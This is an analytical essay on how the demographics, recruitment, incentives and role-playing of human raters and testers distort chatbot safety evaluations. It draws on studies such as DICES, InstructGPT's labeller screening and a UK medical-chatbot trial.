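| Reason for taking part | paid work | paid work | paid work | mainly guidance, information and writing |

The data on users' ages come from Thrive Agency's transcription. They are weighted by messages rather than people, which is the right weighting for measuring the share of replies that are unsafe.

A rater pool can look too young compared with the adult population and still be too old to represent a chatbot's users. Google's researchers worried about having too many raters aged 25 to 34, but that was the one age group whose share of the safety pool (34%) was close to its share of ChatGPT's messages (36%). The pool had too few people under 25, and its share of people over 44 was more than twice the share among users.

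About 21% of LaMDA's safety raters and 15% of InstructGPT's labellers would have to move to a different age band, out of six, to match the age distribution of ChatGPT's users. By chance alone, a random sample of users would typically be off by about 7% with 116 people, the size of the LaMDA sample, and 18% with 19, the size of the InstructGPT sample. LaMDA's raters therefore differed in age from ChatGPT's users by much more than chance would explain, but the InstructGPT survey is too small to show any difference.

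The gap persists in recent work. The 61 evaluators in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* were 22 to 73 years old, with a median age of 37, and only 8% were under 25. By the same measure, about 22% of them would have to change age band to match the users, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

Language is a larger problem than age. A test that uses only English has a coverage gap, because its sample leaves out users who write in other languages. Suppose half of all messages are in other languages, and the unsafe rate is 2% in English and 6% elsewhere. The test would give a rate of 2% when the true rate was 4%. Reweighting could not correct this, because the sample contains no one writing in other languages whose results could be given more weight.

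Some newer tests cover several languages. *REALITYTEST* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines whether chatbots disclose that they are machines when asked. The researchers recruited 784 people from 49 countries through Prolific and collected their questions in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French. The pool is far broader than LaMDA's, but none of the questions are in Portuguese or Arabic, two of the three most common languages on ChatGPT after English.

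Raters differ from users in language and country wherever the audience is global and the raters are all American. Raters in the LaMDA pool also differ from users in age, but there is little sign of a difference in gender. No one has shown that the raters of today's largest systems differ from their users, because the developers do not publish the figures.

### How recruitment rules shape the pool

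Much of the mismatch between raters and users arises before anyone rates a reply, because clients restrict which workers can see a task and workers choose which tasks to accept.

Google limited LaMDA's raters to the United States, and Anthropic began with American workers on Mechanical Turk who held the platform's "Master" qualification, a status for workers with a strong record. Clients on such platforms can also require a minimum approval rate on a worker's past tasks. Filtering on past work keeps out careless workers, but it also favours people who do a lot of paid online work and excludes newcomers who may be more like ordinary users.

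OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT went further and compared candidates' answers with the researchers' own. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model replies, and the researchers treated 75% agreement as a soft cut-off for each task. Suppose that candidates from one group typically agree with the researchers 85% of the time and candidates from another 70%. Most of the second group would fail, and those who passed would be the ones who judged most like the researchers. Reweighting would correct for the pool having too few members of that group, but not for those members being unrepresentative of it.

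The company also wanted people who could recognise offence against many groups. For legal reasons it could not hire contractors by demographic traits, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they were comfortable identifying sensitive speech about. This method selects people who feel they know a group, whether or not they belong to it.

Language requirements can exclude people even from tests designed to be multicultural. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several Asian countries, required annotators to be adults with relevant work experience who were fully bilingual in English and the language they rated. Bilingual raters can follow English instructions and discuss the work with the researchers. But this requirement excludes people who speak only Tamil, who probably rely more than others on the chatbot's Tamil replies. The Indian part of the project had twelve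 annotators, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English.

Researchers can correct some imbalances while they recruit. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) first recruited 21 people through Prolific who were fluent in English and had some teaching experience, then added seven men and seven people aged 50 or older to balance gender and age. Men still made up only 14 of the final 35 participants, up from at most seven of the original 21. The extra recruitment did nothing to balance other traits.

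Workers also choose whether to take part and whether to stay. Google warned people before they chatted with LaMDA that its safety filters were off and that it might say inappropriate things, and let them end the session if they were uncomfortable. Any ethical study would do this, but it means the people most easily upset by a chatbot are the most likely to leave. Every pool described here consists of adults, and people in crisis are unlikely to look for rating work.

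### Answers written by machines

A demographic profile is useful only if the person it describes did the work. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke records and a program that detects machine-written text to estimate that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising takes time and chatbots do it well, so workers have a reason to hand it over. They have less reason to hand over safety ratings, because clicking "safe" or "unsafe" may be quicker than pasting the reply into a chatbot.

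Full automation removes that obstacle. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built a program that answers entire surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, the questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. This shows that such fraud is possible but does not measure how common it is on any platform.

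The harm to a safety test depends on which job a language model takes over. If it does the rating, its verdict is recorded as that of, say, a 60-year-old woman in Lagos, and if her group is rare in the sample, reweighting will give that false answer more weight. If it writes the messages to the chatbot, they will be less varied. *REALITYTEST* compared its participants' questions with 100 machine-generated ones, using a score that rises as the questions in a set become less alike in meaning. The human questions scored 0.85 and the machine-generated ones 0.53. The machine set was small, and 80 of its questions came from a single model. A program that played many different people might produce more variety.

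### When an unrepresentative sample still gives the right answer

Experiments on online samples have produced more representative results than the samples' demographics suggest. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (Coppock, 2019) compared the results of 15 survey experiments on Mechanical Turk workers and on national samples of Americans. Such experiments randomly give participants different versions of a text or question and measure how much the answers change. The effects were similar in the two kinds of sample. Coppock argues that the mix of people mattered little because the experiments affected most kinds of people in much the same way.

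As with comparisons between two models, the mix of raters matters less when measuring a difference than when measuring a level. Crowdworkers can therefore show whether a warning makes a reply seem less dangerous, if the warning works about equally well on everyone, but they cannot show what share of replies users would find unsafe. Coppock's comparison samples were also American, so the result may not hold for users in Brazil or Egypt.

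*REALITYTEST* sorted participants' questions into five strategies, such as asking directly or setting the other party a task, and tried to predict which one each person would choose. Always guessing the most common strategy would have been right 37.3% of the time. Knowing the scenario, such as a customer-service chat or a suspicious message on a dating site, raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, while demographic traits raised it by only 1.0 point and language by 0.1.

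Who writes the questions can matter even when knowing it does not improve prediction accuracy, because accuracy improves only when a trait changes the single most likely strategy. Knowing whether people typed or spoke did not improve accuracy either, yet those who typed were about three times as likely to set the other party a task (14.5% against 4.5%), which was one of the rarer strategies. Similarly, one group of users could ask for dangerous medical advice three times as often as another, and knowing a user's group would still not improve the prediction as long as both groups asked about something else most of the time.

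## Whether different groups judge the same reply differently

A difference between raters and users distorts safety conclusions only if different groups judge the same reply differently. The argument's second premise is that they do. Testing this requires many people from each group to judge the same replies, but ordinary safety tests rarely collect more than five ratings per reply.

### A dataset built to measure disagreement

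Google researchers built a dataset suited to this question from conversations in which people had tried to provoke an early LaMDA-type chatbot. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the two parts of the dataset, whose name stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. Each conversation has at most five turns, and raters judge only the chatbot's last reply.

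For the smaller part, DICES-350, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic groups. They later dropped 19 people for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 raters: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Almost half belonged to Generation Z, the youngest band. The pool is balanced for comparing groups and is not representative, so its average rating does not estimate the average among Americans or chatbot users.

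Each rater answered 16 questions about possible problems, including incitement to hatred, misinformation and brand promotion. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Under this rule, 33% of verdicts were unsafe, just over 60% were safe and 6% were unsure. The rule also means that someone who clicked "yes" by mistake on 2% of the questions would mark about 28% of harmless replies as unsafe, so a group with more careless members would look stricter.

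The larger part, DICES-990, covers 990 conversations and adds raters from a second country. Of its 173 raters, 93 were in India and 80 in the United States. Each rater saw only some of the conversations and answered 24 questions about each one, and 60 to 70 raters judged each conversation.

Black and White raters judged one exchange from DICES-350 differently. The human suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, report that 16 of the 23 Black raters (70%) considered it unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 White raters (36%).

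Chance would produce a gap this wide in about one reply in fifty, so it could produce several among 350 replies. The example is persuasive mainly because it concerns lynching, a form of terror directed at Black Americans, and anyone could have predicted which group would object more.

Some comparisons in DICES are less clear. Aroyo and colleagues measured how much raters in each ethnic group agreed with one another. Latine raters agreed most by a standard reliability measure, but White raters agreed most by the share of people choosing the most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic traits matter more than others, and say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error.

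### People who disagree with themselves

If the same person gives different answers on different days, some of the disagreement between groups may also be noise. To test this, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) ran the study in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* twice. They collected 40 ratings for each of 990 conversations from a pool of 96 people in India and the United States, then repeated this four months later with a pool of 96 that included 19 of the original raters. These two rounds appear to be the source of DICES-990, since together they had 173 different raters, the same number as DICES-990. If so, the study helps to explain DICES but is not independent support for it.

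For about a quarter of the conversations, the raters split almost evenly, with between 15 and 25 votes on each side. An ordinary test would easily miss this. Even if 25 out of 40 people consider a reply unsafe, a panel of three drawn from the same population will call it unsafe only about 68% of the time.

Eleven of the 19 returning raters changed at least ten of their answers. Ten changes would be few for someone who judged 100 conversations in both rounds and so answered 2,500 questions twice. But one rater changed 3,199 answers, which is about 13% even if they judged all 990 conversations both times.

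The researchers also measured how similar any two raters' answers were. For a given conversation, two Americans typically differed on about one of the 24 questions, and two Indians on slightly more than two. Women agreed with each other more than men did, but much of the variation among men came from Indian men in one of the two recruitment pools, who typically differed from each other on more than four questions. That group included at most 12 men, so an apparent difference between the sexes, or between countries, may be due in large part to how a few people did the task.

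### Separating the group from the person

Simple averages are a poor way to compare groups in such data. Different people rated different conversations, and one unusually strict person can contribute hundreds of verdicts. Homan and colleagues therefore combined both parts of DICES, with 252 raters and 101,286 verdicts, and fitted what statisticians call multilevel models. Each verdict depends on a hidden score:

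score = α + a_i + c_j + β₁X₁ + … + β_kX_k + ε

Here α is a common baseline, a_i is the personal strictness of rater i, and c_j is how unsafe conversation j looks to people in general. Each X is 1 if the rater belongs to a given group and 0 if not, and its β is how much membership shifts the score. The last term, ε, is random variation. A score above one cut-off produces "unsure", and a score above a higher one produces "unsafe". The model lets us separate a group's tendency to judge harshly from the strictness of individual raters and the quality of the replies they saw.

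The models are Bayesian. The researchers began with loose assumptions about each quantity and updated them with the data to get a range of plausible values. If the model is right, a 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

In the simplest version of the model, being a woman shifts the score by the same amount in every ethnic group. Homan and colleagues doubted this because of intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's term for how social identities can jointly produce experiences that none of them produces alone. Suppose East Asian men were stricter than White men, and East Asian women were more lenient than White women. The simplest version would average these two differences and could show no difference between East Asian and White raters. A second version therefore let the effects of gender, age and education vary by ethnic group.

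The full tables are in the preprint *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023). In the selection below, a figure above 1 means that a group called replies unsafe more readily than the comparison group, and a figure below 1 means less readily. The comparison groups are White raters for ethnicity, men for gender and younger raters for age. The figures are labelled odds ratios in the preprint, but for this type of model they are only approximate odds ratios, so the direction and the interval matter more than the exact size. The rows for combinations show the additional shift beyond the separate effects of each characteristic.

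| Trait | Without combinations | With combinations |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 3.08 (2.17–4.39) | 1.27 (0.82–2.00) |
| Indigenous | 2.27 (1.24–4.23) | 1.18 (0.48–2.98) |
| East Asian | 0.53 (0.36–0.77) | 0.87 (0.36–2.07) |
| Black | 1.14 (0.78–1.70) | 0.83 (0.46–1.48) |
| Latine | 1.28 (0.89–1.86) | 0.81 (0.45–1.44) |
| Woman | 1.25 (0.98–1.59) | 1.27 (0.85–1.88) |
| Older | 0.67 (0.61–0.74) | 0.65 (0.55–0.77) |
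| East Asian woman, extra shift | — | 0.47 (0.23–0.93) |
| South Asian woman, extra shift | — | 1.56 (0.87–2.83) |

Age is the only trait with a clear effect in both versions. Older raters called fewer replies unsafe. One passage in the preprint states the opposite, but the coefficients and the discussion both match this result. Of the combinations in the table, only East Asian women have an interval that excludes 1.

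Ethnicity on its own has clear effects in the model without combinations of traits, but not in the model with them. Homan and colleagues' conclusion that ethnicity matters only together with other traits is too strong. In the model with combinations, the figure for "South Asian" describes only South Asian raters in a reference case, such as men judging the first batch of conversations, and the rest of the difference moves into the other rows. The two models also predicted verdicts about equally well, as Homan and colleagues acknowledge, so the data give little reason to prefer one over the other.

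Almost everyone in the South Asian category lived in India, so the models cannot separate ethnicity from country. Homan and colleagues note that South Asian women may have lacked the cultural context for some of the conversations on which they disagreed most with others. Some of the more striking results also depend on very few people. The preprint reports that South Asian raters were especially strict about the 350 conversations in the smaller part of DICES. Only people in the United States rated those conversations, and the 2024 paper counts five South Asian raters among them, so that result comes from at most five people.

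Both papers also highlight that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were about three times as likely as comparable White raters to call content unsafe. The interval for this ratio runs from 0.8 to 15.7, and the study had only ten Indigenous raters in total.

### How little a group reveals about a person

Even a reliable difference between group averages may explain little about why individuals disagree. In Homan and colleagues' models, adding demographic traits raised the share of variation explained from 59% to 60%, because each rater's strictness already accounted for most of what the traits could explain. By another of their measures, the traits explain much more, between 28% and 30%, but that figure also includes differences between the three phases in which Google collected the ratings.

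*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) examines several datasets of safety ratings. Accounting for raters' demographic traits reduced the unexplained variation between them by an average of 5.25%, and accounting for their cultural zone reduced it by 5.08%. Each improved the models in all but two datasets, so the group differences were probably not due to chance. But about 95% of the variation remained among raters with the same traits.

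Suppose people fall into two equally large groups, group membership explains 5% of the variation in strictness, and strictness follows a bell curve within each group. If you pick one person at random from each group, the person from the stricter group will be stricter about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ.

Differences between groups can matter for a safety test even when they explain little of the variation in verdicts. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and one calls 20% of replies unsafe while the other calls 30% unsafe. A rater's group explains only about 1.3% of the variation in verdicts, but the unsafe rate is 50% higher in the second group. Sampling bias depends on the gap between the groups' averages, which can be large even when the groups overlap heavily.

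Because the groups overlap, an individual's judgement can't be inferred from the group's, an error social scientists call the ecological fallacy. The lynching example was chosen to show how much ethnicity matters. Even there, guessing "unsafe" for all 48 raters would be correct for 25 of them. Guessing "unsafe" for every Black rater and "not unsafe" for every White rater would be correct for 32, which is better but still wrong for one rater in three.

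A group's general tendency may not hold for a particular reply. Overall, older raters were less likely to call replies unsafe, but 67% of those from Generation X or older objected to the lynching reply, compared with 55% of Generation Z. A developer who adds one older person to a panel can't assume that person's opinion represents older people in general. Asking a language model to answer as a member of some group risks the same mistake on a larger scale.

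Other research has found little difference even between group averages. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* asked its 550 raters to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to book a bargain trip to Iceland before checking one's savings. Raters in England and the United States each chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time, and women and men differed by only two percentage points. The largest gap between sizeable groups was six points, between people aged 18 to 34 (47%) and people aged 45 to 54 (41%).

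These results are evidence that people of different ages and sexes don't disagree about everything. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the raters judged no insults or dangerous instructions and flagged no scenario as inappropriate. The averages also cover many scenarios, so two groups could have the same average while disagreeing about most cases. This would happen if, for example, older raters preferred boldness at work and caution at home, and younger raters preferred the reverse. Nearly all the raters were British or American, so the study could not have found much disagreement between distant cultures.

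### Crowds, experts and countries

A rater's job can matter as much as age or ethnicity. In-house trust-and-safety experts, who write rating guidelines and oversee safety tests, also labelled every conversation in DICES-350. One expert gave each label and five others verified it. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of conversations. The experts alone saw a problem in 30% of conversations, and the crowd's majority alone saw one in 4%.

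On these conversations, the experts' unsafe rate was 26 percentage points higher than the crowd's. The majority rule may explain part of the gap, because a reply that 40% of the crowd consider unsafe still counts as safe. Experts also know the company's policies better, and some policies cover things that many people would not consider dangerous, such as endorsing a brand.

Wang, Díaz and colleagues studied these disagreements in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (2023) and traced them to the structure of the dialogue, its content and the reasons behind the ratings. They asked what each set of labels captures rather than treating the experts' labels as the truth. Either set may miss a veiled insult that only the people it targets would notice.

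DICES covers only two countries and one family of chatbots. Two larger projects cover more countries, but they measure which replies people prefer, not which they consider unsafe. PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) links the backgrounds of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings of live conversations with 21 language models. Community Alignment (Zhang et al., 2025) contains almost 200,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, made by people in five countries.

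Before collecting those comparisons, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries and found that human preferences varied considerably more than the replies of 21 leading models. This makes disagreement harder to measure. When a model gives two nearly identical replies, raters with quite different values may make the same choice, and the data will make them look more alike than they are.

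Fewer studies compare safety judgments across countries. *DIASAFETY-CC* (Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, 2025) extends an existing set of English dialogues to compare safety labels by country, and describes cultural differences in these labels as not yet fully explored.

The wording of the question can also change how far groups appear to disagree. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate AI-generated images for harm to themselves and, separately, for harm to others. Participants consistently rated the harm to others as greater, but the size of the gap varied between demographic groups. Two groups could therefore agree about harm to others but disagree about harm to themselves. The study used images rather than chatbot replies, but chatbot tests also involve choosing whether to ask raters about themselves or about others. Xu and colleagues' raters, for instance,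 guessed how other people would react, which may hide differences in what the raters themselves find offensive.

### How a majority vote erases a minority's judgement

Most tests combine several ratings into one label. *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) warns that doing this by majority vote hides disagreement. The lynching reply shows how the result can depend on who is in the pool. In DICES-350, 36% of the White raters and 66% of everyone else called it unsafe. If those rates held in general, fewer than half of the raters would call it unsafe in any pool that was more than about 53% White.

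LaMDA's safety raters were about 41% White, and in a pool with that makeup, about 54% of people would call the reply unsafe. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 were 68% White, which would lower the figure to about 46%. A majority vote of each whole pool would therefore label the reply unsafe in the first and safe in the second. The 36% comes from only 25 White raters, so the exact share of White raters at which the label changes is uncertain, but the label can change even when every rater is careful and understands the instructions.

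Adding raters cannot solve the problem if a minority sees something that others do not. Suppose that 20% of a pool recognises a coded insult and always marks it unsafe, while the other 80% marks it unsafe 5% of the time. On average, 24% of raters will object. A majority vote turns that steady objection into the following results:

| Raters per reply | Chance that the majority says "unsafe" |
|---|---|
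| 3 | 14.5% |
| 5 | 9.3% |
| 21 | 0.5% |

With three raters, two members of the minority occasionally outvote the third person. With 21, the minority almost never forms a majority of the panel. The developer pays for seven times as many ratings and becomes nearly certain to record the insult as safe, even though one person in five always recognises it.

Removing careless raters can have a similar effect. According to the preprint, Google's researchers looked for people who disagreed with others unusually often, among other warning signs, and checked their answers by hand before excluding anyone. An automatic rule would also exclude a conscientious rater who kept noticing what the others missed.

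### Which replies divide people

Homan and colleagues suggest that raters of colour are more sensitive than White raters to seriously unsafe content. Part of their evidence is that Black and White raters differed more on the 350 conversations from the third phase of data collection, which contained more unsafe material, than on the 990 from the first phase. The estimate for this increase in the gap is 1.68, with an interval from 1.30 to 2.18.

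However, the gap had already widened to 2.06 in the second phase, which used the same 990 conversations as the first. The main change between those phases was the raters. If new raters can widen the gap this much on identical conversations, we can learn little from the third phase about the effect of the content.

A better test compares the groups on conversations that experts had graded from "benign" to "extreme". Only the Indigenous raters responded clearly more to severity than White raters did. Their estimated chance of calling a reply unsafe rose 33 points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' rose 11 points. The model showed no sign that Black raters responded more to severity than White raters did. Ten Indigenous raters are too few to settle the matter, but the results give little support to the idea that worse content generally divides ethnic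 groups more.

How much different groups disagree about a remark may depend more on its target than on its severity. The preprint describes a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which raters' demographic traits correlated with how often they flagged anti-Black social-media posts as offensive. The correlation was weaker for posts that were merely vulgar and for posts written in African-American English. The lynching reply fits this pattern because its words are polite and only someone thinking of the history would object.

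The 34-point gap between Black and White raters on the lynching reply is among the largest reported for any chatbot reply in these studies. If a pool had 15 percentage points too many White raters and 15 too few Black raters, the share of raters calling that reply unsafe would fall by about five points (15% of 34).

A five-point shift caused by an error in the rater pool rarely changes a majority verdict unless opinion is already almost evenly divided, as it was for about a quarter of the 990 conversations. A test that seldom touches on race, religion or sexuality could therefore show almost no difference between groups, yet the same raters could still disagree sharply when a user raises one of those subjects.

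## How being paid to test changes what people expect and do

A chatbot can be more or less safe for testers than for users simply because the two groups use it differently. A nurse might test a chatbot for pay in the morning and ask it about her own rash in the evening. Her age, country and job are the same both times, but she may write different messages, read the replies more or less carefully and end the conversation at a different point.

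A tester follows a client's instructions and wants the client to approve and pay for the work. Testers also often pretend to need something, and most leave after one short session. Any of these differences could change a safety score, but much of the evidence comes from studies in which several changed together.

### Instructions

Xu and colleagues rewrote the instructions for their adversarial task because many workers began by swearing at the bot, which existing filters already caught. The new version suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics. The researchers estimated its effect with logistic regression, which models the odds of an event (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't):

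ln(odds) = base + b₁X₁ + … + b_kX_k

Each X is a feature, such as whether the worker had the new instructions, and e^b is the factor by which that feature multiplies the odds. The regressions also accounted for which bot the worker was talking to. The table gives e^b for three outcomes.

| Feature | Chat partner calls the bot's reply "not OK" | Later rater calls the bot's reply "not OK" | Worker's own message is "not OK" |
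|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | 2.01 | 1.21 | 0.70 |
| Each further message in the conversation | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Each further task the worker does | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| Each task the worker completes in total | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |

Under the new instructions, the odds that chat partners judged a reply unsafe doubled (coefficient 0.70), while the partners' own messages became less offensive. A developer who compared the two rounds without knowing that the instructions had changed could conclude that the bots had become much worse.

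The later raters also judged the bots' replies, but the new instructions raised their odds of an unsafe rating by only 21%. Perhaps the instructions changed what the chat partners counted as unsafe as well as what the bots wrote. Or the open questions may have drawn subtler failures, which the later raters could easily miss when reading the conversation. The regressions can't separate these explanations.

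Instructions can also make testers more polite than users. Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier on messages from Reddit and from ConvAI2, a set of conversations written by crowdworkers. The classifier flagged 16.5% of the Reddit messages and 3.9% of the crowdworkers' messages. The researchers attribute the crowdworkers' low figure to instructions not to use toxic language. Reddit also differs in its topics and users, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

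BlenderBot's rate of unsafe replies also depended heavily on what the other person wrote. When it continued conversations from ConvAI2, which are politer than those from Reddit, the classifier flagged 1.8% of its replies as unsafe, compared with 10.0% for Reddit conversations.

Raters are also sensitive to instructions. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) tested for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first value one sees. They asked 77 workers on Mechanical Turk to score chatbot replies for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. Some workers also saw a reference reply with a score of 100. When workers scored both qualities on one screen, the average score was 72.9 with the reference reply and 58.9 without it.

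The reference reply often made the workers agree more. When each question had its own screen, agreement about coherence rose from 0.15 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although agreement about readability fell slightly. Safety guidelines that include a scored example could have the same effect. If agreement then rises, the raters may be copying the example's standard rather than independently recognizing the same danger. However, the experiment didn't cover safety, and it always showed the reference reply and its score together, so it's unclear which influenced the workers.

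Amazon's Alexa Prize allows a comparison between testers and users from the same customer base. University teams built chatbots for social conversation, and Alexa randomly assigned one to anyone who asked to chat. Afterwards, Alexa asked users to rate how they felt about speaking with the bot again, from 1 to 5 stars. Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) report an average rating of 3.0 in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*. They also recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users to score conversations for how engaging they were. These evaluators gave an average of 2.4 across more than 10,000 conversations.

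Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that people rate a bot lower when they examine it for one quality than when they rate the whole experience. That is plausible, but the recruits also volunteered for the job, and their ratings came from a single month. The month alone is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.6 stars. Users' average rating of the bots rose from 2.76 to 3.16 before the finals, so it started above the recruits' 2.4 and improved by less than the gap. A cleaner comparison would give testers and the public the same chatbot and the same question, which became possible when BlenderBot 3 was released publicly in 2022.

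Users also come to a chatbot with their own expectations, which a rating task may replace with different ones. According to Venkatesh and colleagues, some Alexa users wanted accurate answers and others wanted a friendly listener. Knowing that a machine wrote the text can also change how people judge it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes earlier research in which physicians who didn't know the source rated chatbot answers above those of other physicians. It contrasts this with findings from several fields that people have reservations once they learn an AI was involved. A test that hides the source may therefore overestimate how much users will trust a chatbot's advice, and how likely they are to act on it when it is bad.

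### Payment and approval

On Mechanical Turk, a client can reject work, which lowers the worker's approval rate. Workers with low rates can lose access to some tasks. Santhanam and colleagues, for example, accepted only workers with a rate above 80% and more than 500 approved tasks. Workers therefore have a reason to produce what clients seem to want. In adversarial collection, clients seem to want unsafe replies from the chatbot, and the worker who tries to provoke such a reply is also the first to label it.

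In Xu and colleagues' regressions, the baseline odds of a "not OK" label were about 2.8 times as high when the chat partner judged the reply as when a later rater did. This is consistent with chat partners labelling generously because they wanted to succeed, but they may also notice an insult more easily than an onlooker does. The baseline describes only one reference bot under the original instructions.

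Paid work also gives people practice. Xu and colleagues found that the odds of getting an unsafe reply rose by 3% or 4% with each additional task, which would roughly double them after 20 tasks. Workers who succeeded early also tended to return. The odds of an unsafe reply on a worker's first task were about 10% higher for every task that worker eventually completed. Xu and colleagues welcomed this because it made collecting unsafe replies more efficient.

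Paying raters by the task rewards speed. Santhanam and colleagues were surprised to find that workers who finished faster than average agreed with one another more than slower workers did. The slower workers may have thought harder and reached more individual conclusions, or they may have been distracted. Two of the paper's tables give different counts of fast and slow workers, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, a client who keeps only the raters who agree with one another could be selecting those who spend the least time on each reply.

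Neither paper varied the amount of pay or the threat of rejection, so these results show how paid workers behave but not how much of that behaviour is due to money. For example, unpaid volunteers would also get better at breaking a chatbot with practice.

### Acting out someone else's problem

Testers seldom have the problem they ask about. In *Health Inquiry with AI* (2026), 48 people read about a fictional character's health problem and then chatted with a bot from that character's perspective. The researchers chose this method to keep the topics consistent and protect participants' privacy. *LLMs for health* (2026) asked participants to imagine having anaemia or an eating disorder and consulting a chatbot about it. In one example scenario, the chatbot "answers all your questions", so participants assessed the risks of an imagined conversation that the scenario had already described as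 successful.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a much larger study with live conversations. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, with groups balanced to resemble the national population, and paid each £2.25. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, worded like "You have a persistent headache…", and agreed on the right response to each. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant received up to two scenarios. For each one, they had to choose one of five options, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice.

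Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, such as the National Health Service site.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

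GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of its direct tests but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. The share fell from 99.2% to 67.0% for Llama 3 and from 90.8% to 73.2% for Command R+. This was partly because participants left things out. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in just seven of those.

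The second loss came after the model replied, when participants often left a correct suggestion out of their final answer, perhaps because it was hard to recognise. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct. Participants' final lists were hardly more accurate, at 38.7% correct.

Some failures had little to do with the participants. When two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

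It is harder to say how often this would happen to people who are really ill. StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes the participants as "people pretending to be patients". Their task should be easier than real life, because they read symptoms that doctors have already put into words, while a patient has to notice and describe them. But a patient can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse when lying down, and has far more reason to keep asking than a participant who earns £2.25 whatever the answer.

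Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios leave out the urgency and stress of having life-threatening symptoms. Fear might make a patient describe every detail, or panic and miss the advice. The size and direction of the resulting error are therefore unknown.

The comparison between the chatbot groups and the control group is more reliable than the percentages, because participants in every group were acting. It could still mislead if acting harms conversation more than it harms searching. A chatbot may ask for personal details that the participant has to invent, while a search needs only a few keywords from the scenario. The researchers also assigned people to chatbots at random, whereas real users choose them and may be better at using them.

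The study ran from August to October 2024, so its figures don't describe the models people use in 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. The gap between a model's own answers and what people concluded after talking with it is the more lasting result, because it shows that testing the model alone can miss most of the problem.

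Human actors may be imperfect stand-ins for patients, but replacing them with software made the predictions much worse. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their scores for naming conditions on each scenario also showed no relationship to the human scores.

### Harm that a transcript doesn't show

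Some replies are dangerous only for certain readers, and a rater who sees just the conversation can't tell who the reader is. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. The chatbot recommends a moderate calorie deficit and warns against eating fewer than 1,200 calories a day. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could contribute to a relapse in a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

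Kempermann and colleagues collected answers to health and financial questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A judge then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a profile and once for each client. The table shows the average scores for the health questions.

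| Model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
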